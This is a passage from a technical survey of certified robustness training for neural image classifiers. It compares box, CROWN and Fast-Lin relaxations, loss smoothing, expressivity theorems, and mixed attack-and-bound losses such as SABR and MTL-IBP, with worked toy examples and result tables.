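Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter relaxations. One is discontinuity: a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one neuron. Let x range over [−1, 1], let w be the only trainable parameter, and let the margin be

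ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For any w between −1 and 1 the true minimum is 1, because the neuron is off at x = −1. The neuron's input lies in [w − 1, w + 1], so it is unstable, and the relaxations give these lower bounds:

- the box gives 1, which is exact;
- Fast-Lin uses a lower line of slope (w + 1)/2 and gives (w² + 1)/2;
- CROWN gives 1 when w is negative, because it picks the lower line z = 0, and gives w when w is positive, because it picks z = ẑ.

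As w passes from just below zero to just above it, CROWN's bound falls from 1 to almost 0, although the network's outputs hardly change. The gradient does not reflect this drop. At w = 0.01, a tiny decrease in w would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient is +1, so the optimiser increases w instead. Just below zero the gradient is 0, so an update driven by other images can push w above zero and cause the drop. In a large network, any neuron whose input interval is centred on zero can cause such a jump.

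The hybrid box bound can jump when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) for x in [−1, 1], so their difference is always 0. While they are unstable, each gets the separate interval [0, 1 + w], and the lower bound on their difference is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons are always active, their formulas cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Before that point, the gradient favours smaller w, which is away from the jump.

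Jovanović and colleagues tested whether jumps harm training by loosening the box in two ways. One version widens each interval before a ReLU by a constant ω at both ends. The other widens it by an amount that varies between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, so it is always at least as tight but has jumps. With ω = 1 on the convolutional MNIST network, the constant version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0%, averaged over four runs. A sawtooth with one jump per unit reached 81.8%, but one with a thousand jumps per unit fell to 57.0%. So a bound can be at least as tight everywhere and still train a much worse network. With ω = 0.5, however, a thousand jumps per unit made almost no difference (81.9% against 82.0%), and these experiments don't measure how much CROWN's own jumps harm training.

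### A bound that bends

The other property is sensitivity. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient and everything else stays fixed, the bound is a function of δ. For these relaxations, each piece of that function is a ratio of two polynomials. Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the highest degree those polynomials can reach. The box has sensitivity 1, so its bound is piecewise linear. Fast-Lin's bound in the example, (w² + 1)/2, already has degree 2 because the slope of the lower line depends on w and multiplies another term that also depends on w.

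The degree grows quickly with depth and width. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, their formulas give a maximum degree of 60,000 under Fast-Lin or CROWN and 20,100 under CROWN on box intervals, but only 1 under the box and the hybrid box. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But these are worst-case limits, and a polynomial of very high degree can be almost linear over the range that training explores.

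Jovanović and colleagues also give an example of each failure. In one small random network, gradient ascent on the CROWN bound dropped at a discontinuity and ended below the value that ascent on the box bound reached. In another, ascent on Fast-Lin's bound stopped at a poor local maximum. They picked these networks from a larger sample because the networks illustrated the point well, so the examples show only that the failures can happen.

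Every relaxation that did worse than the box has at least one of the two defects: the hybrid box is discontinuous, Fast-Lin is sensitive, and both versions of CROWN have both defects. This fits the explanation, but the box is the only one of the five with neither defect, so any other trait unique to the box would fit the table equally well.

Repairing the defects one at a time did not help. If CROWN always uses the lower line z = ẑ, it no longer switches between lines, but a new jump appears where a neuron becomes always off. Using the same line for neurons that are always off removes that jump but makes the bound far looser. Training with either variant produced worse networks than training with CROWN, and none of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried outperformed the box relaxation.

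### Smoothness and regularisation

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. Linear relaxations such as CROWN bound the margin of each incorrect class over the correct one by a linear function of the input, g·x + b, whose slopes g depend on the weights. They prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change from one training step to the next, and this limit grows with how sensitive g is to the weights. Box propagation has g = 0, so the terms in the limit that measure this sensitivity vanish.

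Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 8/255. Early on, while the radius was small, Wong and Kolter's bound gave a loss of 0.85 and the box gave 1.64. As the radius grew, the loss varied much more along the gradient direction under the linear relaxations than under the box. The box ended with a certified accuracy of 26.81%, compared with 26.09% for Wong and Kolter's bound and 24.18% for CROWN on box intervals. Lee and colleagues then designed a relaxation that stays tight but sets many of the lower lines' slopes to zero to keep g smooth, and it reached 29.08%.

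Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a form of continuity that CROWN and the hybrid box lack. The objection does not affect the last experiment, which is good evidence that a tight bound can outperform the box at a large radius once its loss is easier to optimize.

Zhang and colleagues conjectured instead that linear relaxations over-regularise the network, constraining its weights too much. When they trained a small MNIST network with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method, the norm of one layer's weights stayed flat and then began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, while the certified error rose. This evidence comes from one layer of one network, and the shrinking weights could just as easily be a result of failed training as its cause.

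Other researchers attribute the strong regularisation to the box. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, write that this regularisation severely reduces accuracy, and Balauca and colleagues suspect that it is also what makes networks certifiable at large radii. A larger radius leaves more neurons unstable, so training needs stronger regularisation to stabilise them, and a tight relaxation may not provide enough. The two views are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the weights, whereas the box also penalises unstable neurons and paths that cancel.

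### CROWN-IBP: tight at first, loose at the end

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, CROWN-IBP, combines the two kinds of bound. For each batch it works as follows:

1. Propagate boxes forward to get l and u for every neuron, along with the box bound on each margin.
2. Choose CROWN's upper and lower lines for each unstable ReLU, using those values of l and u.
3. Run CROWN's backward pass once, from the margins to the input, to get a second lower bound on each margin.
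4. Average the two bounds, with weight β on the CROWN bound and 1 − β on the box bound.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss from the average, and add a share of the ordinary loss if desired.

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss still bounds the worst case. In most of the experiments, β falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows. The CROWN bound stabilizes early training, when the boxes are very loose, and by the end training uses only the box bound.

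CROWN-IBP needs less computation than full CROWN because its backward pass starts only from the margins, not from every neuron. With ten classes, this pass takes about ten times as long as running the network.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with box training on the same large architecture, using the best of three loss weightings for each method. CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy from 91.53% to 92.98% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and from 29.19% to 33.06% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it also raised accuracy on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues reported a higher certified accuracy for box training at 8/255, 31.56%, but this depended on an extra PGD loss, and they got 26.48% without it. These results date from 2019, and researchers have since retuned both methods.

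Keeping the tight bound until the end of training worked at a small radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues did this by holding β at 1, and certified accuracy rose from 44.81% to 53.97%. At large radii it works badly. In Jovanović and colleagues' tests on the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the CROWN bound alone gave 75.4%, while the version that ends on the box gave 86.6%, about the same as plain box training.

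### Training with noise on the weights

If jumps and bends in the loss hinder training, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at weights θ with its average over random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred at θ with standard deviation σ. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, if the original does not grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local minima shallower. Too small a σ leaves these local minima in place, while too large a σ flattens the loss or moves its minimum.

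In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the CROWN bound averaged around w = 0 is about 0.54, with a slope of about −3.5. The optimiser now moves w downwards, to the side where the bound is 1.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. The first, PGPE, draws random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss with each change added and with it subtracted, and combines the differences into a gradient estimate. It needs no backpropagation and responds to jumps in the loss because it compares actual loss values. But it needs so much computation that training an MNIST network of about 5,000 weights, with 256 evaluations per step, took 304 GPU-hours.

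The PGPE experiments used three-layer networks. All the networks were certified with the same complete verifier, MN-BAB, so that the certification method did not vary with the relaxation used in training. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent.

| Data and radius | Box, ordinary gradient | Box, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
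| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

Box training gives the best result in every row with ordinary gradients, but CROWN training does when PGPE is used. Part of this reversal occurs because PGPE makes box training three to four points worse. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, on which box bounds are usually vacuous, and this may have put box training at a disadvantage. CROWN training still gains a lot from PGPE in some settings, including nearly eight points on MNIST at radius 0.3. At the two larger radii, however, the best network overall is the one trained on boxes with ordinary gradients.

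RGS needs less compute than PGPE. It averages the ordinary gradient at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights, which only doubles the compute needed to train with CROWN. Unlike PGPE, however, its gradient estimate misses jumps in the loss. Around w = 0 in the example, it averages slopes of 0 and 1 to get about +0.5, which still moves w in the wrong direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the loss is discontinuous. Any gains from RGS are therefore more likely to come from smoothing bends in the loss than from accounting for jumps.

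They used RGS to train five-layer networks at small radii. The last column of the table of certified accuracies shows MTL-IBP, a leading method that mixes box bounds with attacks.

| Data and radius | Weights | Box | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 166,000 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 | 96.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 | 53.81 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.17 million | 13.92 | not reported | 19.73 | 18.07 |

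On CIFAR-10, CROWN beats the box by almost eight points even without smoothing, so the paradox does not appear at this radius. RGS adds nearly two more points. In a wider network with 1.25 million weights, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34% and MTL-IBP reached 56.36%.

However, a larger network can make up for a looser bound. A seven-layer network with 17.2 million weights reached 63.24% when trained with MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues could not train that architecture with CROWN because computing the bounds takes too long. Even the 281,000-weight network took roughly 350 GPU-hours to train with RGS, compared with one hour for box training.

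At large radii, CROWN with RGS still had lower certified accuracy than the box when training started from scratch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the five-layer network reached 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for the box. When Balauca and colleagues started from the box-trained weights instead, CROWN with RGS raised certified accuracy slightly, to 29.25%. On MNIST at 0.3, it raised certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69%.

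### Relaxations or optimisers

A failure of the optimiser has a simple test: do weights exist that score better under the same relaxation than the weights that training on it found? Jovanović and colleagues certified each of their networks with all five relaxations, which provides the answer for the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3. (The CROWN and Fast-Lin columns in their printed results appear to be swapped, judging by the paper's other tables, and the figures here allow for that.)

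| Certified with | Network trained on that relaxation | Better network found another way |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid box | 83.7% | 86.8%, trained on the box |
| CROWN on box intervals | 75.4% | 78.0%, trained with CROWN-IBP |
| CROWN | 70.2% | 74.0%, trained on Fast-Lin |

In all three cases, better weights existed in the same architecture, but gradient descent on the relaxation's own loss did not find them. For the hybrid box, this explains the whole paradox, because those better weights are the ones box training found. The test scores come from single runs, but the gaps of 2.6 to 3.8 points are several times the variation between seeds that Jovanović and colleagues measured for box training, which was about half a point.

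The test is less conclusive for CROWN. It shows that the optimiser lost about four points, but the box-trained network is still almost thirteen points higher under its own bound. Nobody has exhibited weights for this architecture that CROWN certifies at 86.8%, and such weights may not exist. Part of the gap at large radii could therefore come from limits on what the relaxation can certify. At small radii, where CROWN often performs better and smoothing increases its lead, the optimiser and the computing budget seem to be the main obstacles. Even there, the relaxation is partly responsible, because its rules for choosing lines produce a loss that is hard to optimise.

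Baader and colleagues expect that tighter relaxations would yield better networks if someone solved the optimisation problem. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes box bounds as the method of choice for certified training because they are easy to optimise, and tighter bounds as preferable inside branch-and-bound verifiers. The four training methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared in 2026 all use box bounds for at least part of the computation.

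## What certifiable networks can represent

The fourth premise behind certified training is that an accurate network with tight bounds exists for gradient descent to find. Mathematicians can test this premise without training anything. If the bounds may be off by a small amount, such a network exists for every continuous function, even when the bounds are computed by box propagation. But no network can compute even the larger of two numbers if its triangle relaxation bounds must be exact on every input region.

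### Box bounds as close as desired

The first positive result is due to Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and let δ be any positive error. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the domain,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ box bounds of the network on B ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B. (The interval on the left counts as empty if its ends cross.) A single network has to work for every box, large or small. When a box shrinks to a point, its bounds become the network's output, so the theorem includes the classical result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

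The classical result alone is not enough, because networks that compute the same function can have different box bounds, as in the earlier example of the two cancelling ReLUs.

Their proof builds the network as follows:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2.
2. Lay a grid over the domain, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 within a grid cell.
3. For each slice, find the grid boxes on which f lies above the slice. For each of these, build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the grid box and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
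4. Add up the slice's bumps to get a sum s, and cap it at 1 with the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − s).
5. Multiply each slice's output by δ/2, add the results together, and add the minimum of f.

The cap keeps the bounds tight. An input box may overlap the edges of a hundred bumps, each with bounds of [0, 1], so the bounds on their sum can be as wide as [0, 100]. After the cap the bounds are at most [0, 1], so a slice adds an error no larger than its own height. Slices far below the values of f on the box have exact bounds of [1, 1], and slices far above them have [0, 0]. In between, f crosses the slices, so [0, 1] is correct. Only a few slices near the minimum and maximum of f add any error.

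For example, Baader and colleagues approximate f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] with five slices, which gives δ = 1.6. For x between −1 and 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, but the network's box bounds are [−2, 1.2]. The bounds leave out the values of f above 1.2 because they are sound for the network, which only approximates f.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most activation functions in common use. They built bumps from steep ramps that approximate steps. For m inputs, this takes 4m + 2 ReLUs per bump instead of 10m − 3.

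They also derive a consequence for robustness. Suppose a continuous two-class classifier f is robust at radius ε on a finite set of images and never equals the decision threshold inside the balls around them. Then some network agrees with f on all those images, and box propagation proves it robust at radius ε on each one. Choosing δ smaller than the least distance between f and the threshold anywhere in the balls keeps the network's box bounds on the correct side.

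### Why the proof is not a training method

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even dividing each pixel's range in two gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. The construction also requires knowing f, while someone who wants a classifier usually has only labelled examples.

Baader and colleagues state that they offer no training method. They conclude that if training fails to find a certifiable network as good as a given robust one, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. However, a large enough network might be larger than anyone could ever store.

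Wang and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can rewrite every network so that its box bounds become tight. Rewriting an accurate network is therefore not an efficient way to avoid the grid in general. They consider networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, and the problem of computing the minimum and maximum output to within δ. This problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard for any δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, the problem is trivial because 1/2 is always close enough to both.

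The proof turns a logical formula into a network. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ; otherwise it is at most 1/2 − δ. An efficient rewriting procedure, followed by one pass of box propagation, would therefore decide whether any given formula can be satisfied. This is a worst-case result about networks that encode hard formulas, so a trained image classifier might be easier to rewrite.

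### Three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a limit of box propagation using three data points. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label, and 0 has a positive one. The intervals around them don't overlap at any radius below 1, so a classifier can be robust at all of those radii. But for every ReLU network, of any size and shape, there is a radius below 1 at which box propagation fails to prove all three points robust.

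Suppose a network succeeded at every radius below 1. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at several points, box propagation gives bounds that include that output for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points. The bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 must therefore include 0, so box propagation cannot prove that the output is positive there.

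For any one radius r below 1, however, a very small network is enough. A ramp that rises from 0 at x = a to 1 at x = b is

step(x; a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − a)/(b − a)).

Its box bounds are exact, because it never decreases and each operation has only one varying input. Now let

f(x) = step(x; r − 2, −r) − step(x; r, 2 − r) − 1/2.

Both ramps are flat on all three intervals of radius r, so box propagation gives exactly 1/2 on the interval around 0 and exactly −1/2 on the other two.

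With r = 0.9, this network is robust at every radius below 1, but box propagation stops certifying it at 0.95. At radius 0.96, the left ramp can be as low as 0.7 and the right ramp as high as 0.3, which gives a lower bound of 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1. The left ramp is 0.7 only at x = −0.96, where the right ramp is 0, so the true minimum is 0.2. Choosing r closer to 1 moves the point of failure closer to 1 but never removes it. It also makes the ramps steeper, with a slope of 5 at r = 0.9 and 500 at r = 0.999.

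Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then about 60% at best, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem gives little support for this explanation because it requires one network to succeed at every radius up to the point where the classes touch, whereas a benchmark fixes one radius in advance.

They also prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer, which does hold at a fixed radius. The data are points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1, and the network must output the exact label at each point. For any radius 0 < α ≤ 1, box propagation cannot prove such a network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At α = 0.5, that means nine or more points. A ReLU that has switched on stays on, so the output of a network with one hidden layer can turn downwards only if later neurons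 cancel the slopes of earlier ones. Box propagation adds up the absolute values of those slopes, and the sum grows with every turn.

One more layer removes this limit. A ramp between each pair of neighbouring points needs two hidden layers and gives exact bounds for any number of points at any fixed radius below 1. If the network only has to be robust, and box bounds don't have to prove it, one hidden layer is enough at all those radii.

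### Exact bounds with one input

In 2023 Baader and colleagues asked which functions other relaxations can bound exactly. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. A relaxation can express such a function if some finite ReLU network computes it exactly and the relaxation gives that network's exact minimum and maximum on every input box. The table gives the answers for functions of one input.

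| Relaxation | All increasing or decreasing functions | All convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with every lower line of slope 0, or every one of slope 1 | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Joint relaxation of a whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

Box propagation can give tight bounds for increasing functions because a sum of rising ramps computes them, and all the ramps reach their lowest values at the same end of the interval. It fails on the convex function |x|. Since |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1, Mirman and colleagues' theorem implies that the box bounds on some interval strictly between these points include 1, although |x| is less than 1 throughout that interval.

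The triangle relaxation is exact for |x| on [−1, 1] in more than one form. For −x + 2·ReLU(x), it gives a lower bound of 0, because it constrains the ReLU's output to be at least 0 and at least x. CROWN with only the lower line of slope 0 gives a bound of −1, the minimum of −x. To be exact, it needs the form ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which it gives the range [0, 1].

A convex function with k bends has 2ᵏ encodings of the type −x + 2·ReLU(x), since the ReLU at each bend can be active on its left or its right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while CROWN with lower lines of slope 0 is exact for only one network of a similar form. This is one reason Baader and colleagues expect tighter relaxations to yield better networks.

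### The larger of two numbers

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails on a function that needs just one ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the true maximum is 1. Box propagation gives x₁ − x₂ the interval [−1, 1] and the ReLU's output the interval [0, 1]. Adding x₂, which is at most 1, gives an upper bound of 2.

The triangle relaxation lowers this to the earlier figure of 1.5, which is still too high.

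Another encoding can repair this particular bound. Since the answer never exceeds 1 on the unit square, the network

1 − ReLU(1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

computes the same function there. The outer ReLU cannot be negative, so the upper bound is now exactly 1, even with box propagation. But if both inputs range only from 0 to 0.5, the cap at 1 has no effect. The triangle bound is then 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

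Baader and colleagues prove that no encoding avoids this. For every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two real inputs, there is a box on which its triangle bounds are not exact. The proof has three steps:

1. A finite network bends along only finitely many lines. So there is a small square, centred on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, in which every ReLU either stays in one state or switches exactly on the diagonal.
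2. Inside that square, all the ReLUs that switch can be merged into one, layer by layer, without loosening the triangle bounds. This leaves a network of the form b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
3. After shifting and rescaling the square, the only such network that computes the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its triangle bound is too high.

The triangle is the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU, so the result holds for every relaxation that treats neurons separately. The exact answer is easy to find by other means because the maximum function never decreases when an input grows. Its largest value on any box is therefore at the corner where both inputs are largest.

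### What joint relaxations add

The earlier joint relaxation, which relates the ReLU's output to the inputs, gives the plain network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) its exact upper bound of 1 on the unit square. It is also exact on every smaller box, because the network's output is linear in x₁, x₂ and the ReLU's output, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. Mao and colleagues extend this to any number of inputs by nesting maxima, as in max(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃).

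Joint relaxations that don't cover the whole network at once still give arbitrarily loose bounds on some networks. One of the two ways Mao and colleagues give to restore exactness is to rewrite the network. For any piecewise linear function and any single convex input region, some network computes the function on that region and has exact bounds there under the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. Their proof clips the network's output to the function's true minimum and maximum on the region. This doesn't help with verification, because building such a network requires already knowing the bounds that a verifier is meant to compute.

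This rewriting theorem meets an easier standard than the one used in the impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations, although Mao and colleagues describe the two results as a sharp contrast. The theorem requires exact bounds only on one region chosen in advance, not on every box. Box propagation can also meet this standard, because capping any network's output at its true minimum and maximum over the region makes the box bounds exact there, as in the capped version of the maximum. The plain maximum network is better evidence that joint relaxations can express more, because its joint bounds are exact on every box in the square.

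The other way is to divide the input region. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any piece whose set of possible activations remains convex after every layer. In the earlier example, two neurons could output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1), which the relaxation wrongly allowed. Splitting the inputs into three cases (first neuron off, second neuron off, both on) gives three convex sets that all exclude (1, 1), because one output is 0 in the first two cases and the outputs add up to at most 1 in the third. The lower bound rises from 0 to the true minimum of 1.

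Existing certified training methods use single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with joint relaxations might work better, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

### Close is possible where exact is not

The theorems about approximation and exactness are consistent because they have different requirements. For δ = 0.01, some network has box bounds within 0.01 of the true range of max(x₁, x₂) on every box in the unit square. A smaller δ requires a different network, usually a larger one with steeper ramps, and the sequence never reaches an error of zero. The impossibility theorem also covers only networks that compute the maximum exactly, which the approximating networks need not do.

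Exact bounds become possible again on a computer, where inputs are floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose box bounds exactly match the range of the rounded function on every box with inputs between −1 and 1. This is possible because there are only finitely many such inputs and boxes. In the three-point example, the largest single-precision number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so a network has to succeed only up to that radius, not at infinitely many radii approaching 1.

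The proof must account for rounding, which breaks parts of the 2019 construction. The subnetwork that Baader and colleagues use to compute the smaller of two numbers can return 0 when the inputs are 1 and a tiny positive number. Rounding also allows Hwang and colleagues' theorem to hold even for networks with no activation function other than the identity, because rounding errors make these networks nonlinear. In exact arithmetic, they could compute only linear functions plus a constant.

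### What this implies about the size of the certifiable set

Certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function, even when box propagation is used to certify them. Requiring exact analysis is much more restrictive, but a certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, so a small error in the bound matters only when the true minimum margin is close to zero.

The theorems are less informative about how many weight settings are certifiable, because they require only one suitable network for each function. The count of encodings for convex functions is a partial exception, but it applies only to one input and one family of networks.

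None of these results directly concerns trained networks. The positive theorems set no limit on network size, and none of the theorems involves a training algorithm or a finite sample of data. The loose bounds that Salman and colleagues measured on trained networks are therefore compatible with all of them. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 99% and the best accuracy of provably robust networks below 63%. Box propagation does not rule out close approximations to the right function, so the gap must have other causes. Candidates include network size, the optimiser, the training data and the difficulty of robust classification itself.

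## Mixing attacks and bounds in training, and the results so far

Adversarial training gives accurate networks that are hard to certify, while box training makes them easier to certify but less accurate. Most of the best certified accuracies now come from training on a mixture of the two losses. The mixture constrains the weights less than box training does, so certifying the network after training takes a stronger verifier.

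### A small box around an attacked point

Box bounds become looser as the input box grows. SABR, one of the leading methods, therefore propagates only a small box, placed where an attack has found the network to be weak. For each training image x₀ it takes three steps:

1. Run PGD to find a damaging input x′ in the ball of radius ε.
2. Move x′ towards x₀ until a box of radius τε around it fits inside the ball. The ratio τ lies between 0 and 1.
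3. Propagate this small box through the network and compute the cross-entropy loss from its margin bounds.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.2. If PGD raises the pixel to 0.6, SABR moves the centre of the small box back to 0.58, so the box runs from 0.56 to 0.60.

SABR becomes adversarial training at τ = 0, where the box shrinks to a point, and ordinary box training at τ = 1. For values in between, the bounds don't cover most of the ball, and damaging inputs could lie anywhere in the uncovered part. At τ = 0.2, the small box spans a fifth of the permitted range for each colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the box fills a negligible share of the ball's volume.

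### Averaging the attack and the bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed three simpler mixtures. Let L_attack be the loss at the input that an attack finds, and L_box the loss computed from box bounds over the whole ball. A coefficient α between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the bound:

- MTL-IBP averages the losses: (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_box.
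- Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which gives L_attack^(1 − α) · L_box^α.
- CC-IBP averages the margins, (1 − α) · m_attack + α · m_box, and computes the cross-entropy loss from the result.

A variant of the earlier toy network, in which the correct class has a constant score of 3 instead of 5, shows how these losses behave. Its margin is 3 − p − q, where p = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and q = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Each input can again move by up to 2 from zero. At (2, 2) the margin is −1, so an attacker can fool this network, and the true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.31.

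Suppose the attack starts at (0, 0). As in the earlier example, it stays there, so it returns a margin of 3. The box bound on the margin is 3 − 4 − 4 = −5.

| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack loss) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| 1 (box loss) | 5.01 | 5.01 | 5.01 |

De Palma and colleagues prove that the CC-IBP loss is never above the MTL-IBP loss for any convex loss function, including cross-entropy. In this example, SABR with τ = α would give the same values as CC-IBP, because a small box around (0, 0) has a margin bound of 3 − 8τ and CC-IBP's averaged margin is 3 − 8α.

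When a loss comes from valid bounds, a value below ln 2, or 0.69, certifies the image. Here MTL-IBP gives 0.54 at α = 0.1 and Exp-IBP gives 0.49 at α = 0.5, yet the network is not robust. The mixed losses are therefore not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, and a low value does not certify the image. The error arises only when the attack misses the worst input. If the attack had found (2, 2), its loss would be 1.31 and no mixture could be lower. The loss doesn't show whether the attack found the worst input, so a separate verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, has to produce every certificate after training.

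### One coefficient from attack to bound

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it increases continuously with α, from the attack loss at α = 0 to the box loss at α = 1. MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP all qualify, as does SABR with τ in place of α.

They hypothesize that this range matters more than the formula. All three of their mixtures matched or beat the best earlier results on several image datasets, which supports this hypothesis. A later comparison by Kaulen and colleagues also supports it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP performed about equally well and Exp-IBP slightly worse, and at 8/255 MTL-IBP was only slightly ahead of the others.

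De Palma and colleagues found that choosing α to bring the mixed loss closer to the true worst-case loss, as some earlier methods aimed to do, did not reliably produce a better network. In their account, the best α depends on the verifier that will check the network afterwards. A weak verifier needs a large α, because training has to tighten the bounds more, while a strong one allows a small α and so a more accurate network.

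The best settings depend strongly on the radius. In an automated search by Kaulen and colleagues, good MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 had an α of 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255, but 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, τ was 0.01 to 0.03 at the smaller radius and 0.3 to 0.5 at the larger one. Even a tiny α can have a large effect, because the box loss can be far larger than the attack loss. In the toy example, an α of 0.01 doubles the MTL-IBP loss. The search only covered values from 0.001 to 0.5, and several of the chosen values are at the ends of that range, so better settings may exist outside it.

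### Retuning every method

By 2024 it was hard to tell which methods were better, because papers quoted one another's results even though they used different training schedules and verifiers. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) put the main methods into one library, tuned each of them, and certified every network with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. They also corrected the handling of batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's values using their average and spread over a batch of images. Some earlier code used different statistics for the ordinary loss and the robust loss, so the two losses came from slightly different networks.

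Almost every method improved, and the newer ones lost much of their lead. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified accuracy of plain box training rose from 93.10% to 93.80%, while the best newer result, from TAPS, rose from 93.62% to 93.95%. TAPS propagates boxes through the first part of a network and runs an attack inside the second part, so the boxes' overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

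The retuned networks also showed why a small weight on the bound can be enough. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness (the true radius divided by the box radius) consistently had higher certified accuracy. The best networks had a tightness close to 0, so their box bounds were very loose and their certificates depended on branch and bound. At larger radii, tightness was much higher and was not clearly related to certified accuracy.

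Networks trained with different methods mostly fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues took six networks for MNIST at ε = 0.3, each trained with a different method, and counted how many the verifier could certify on each of the 10,000 test images. It certified none of the six on 452 images. If the failures were independent, that number would have been close to zero.

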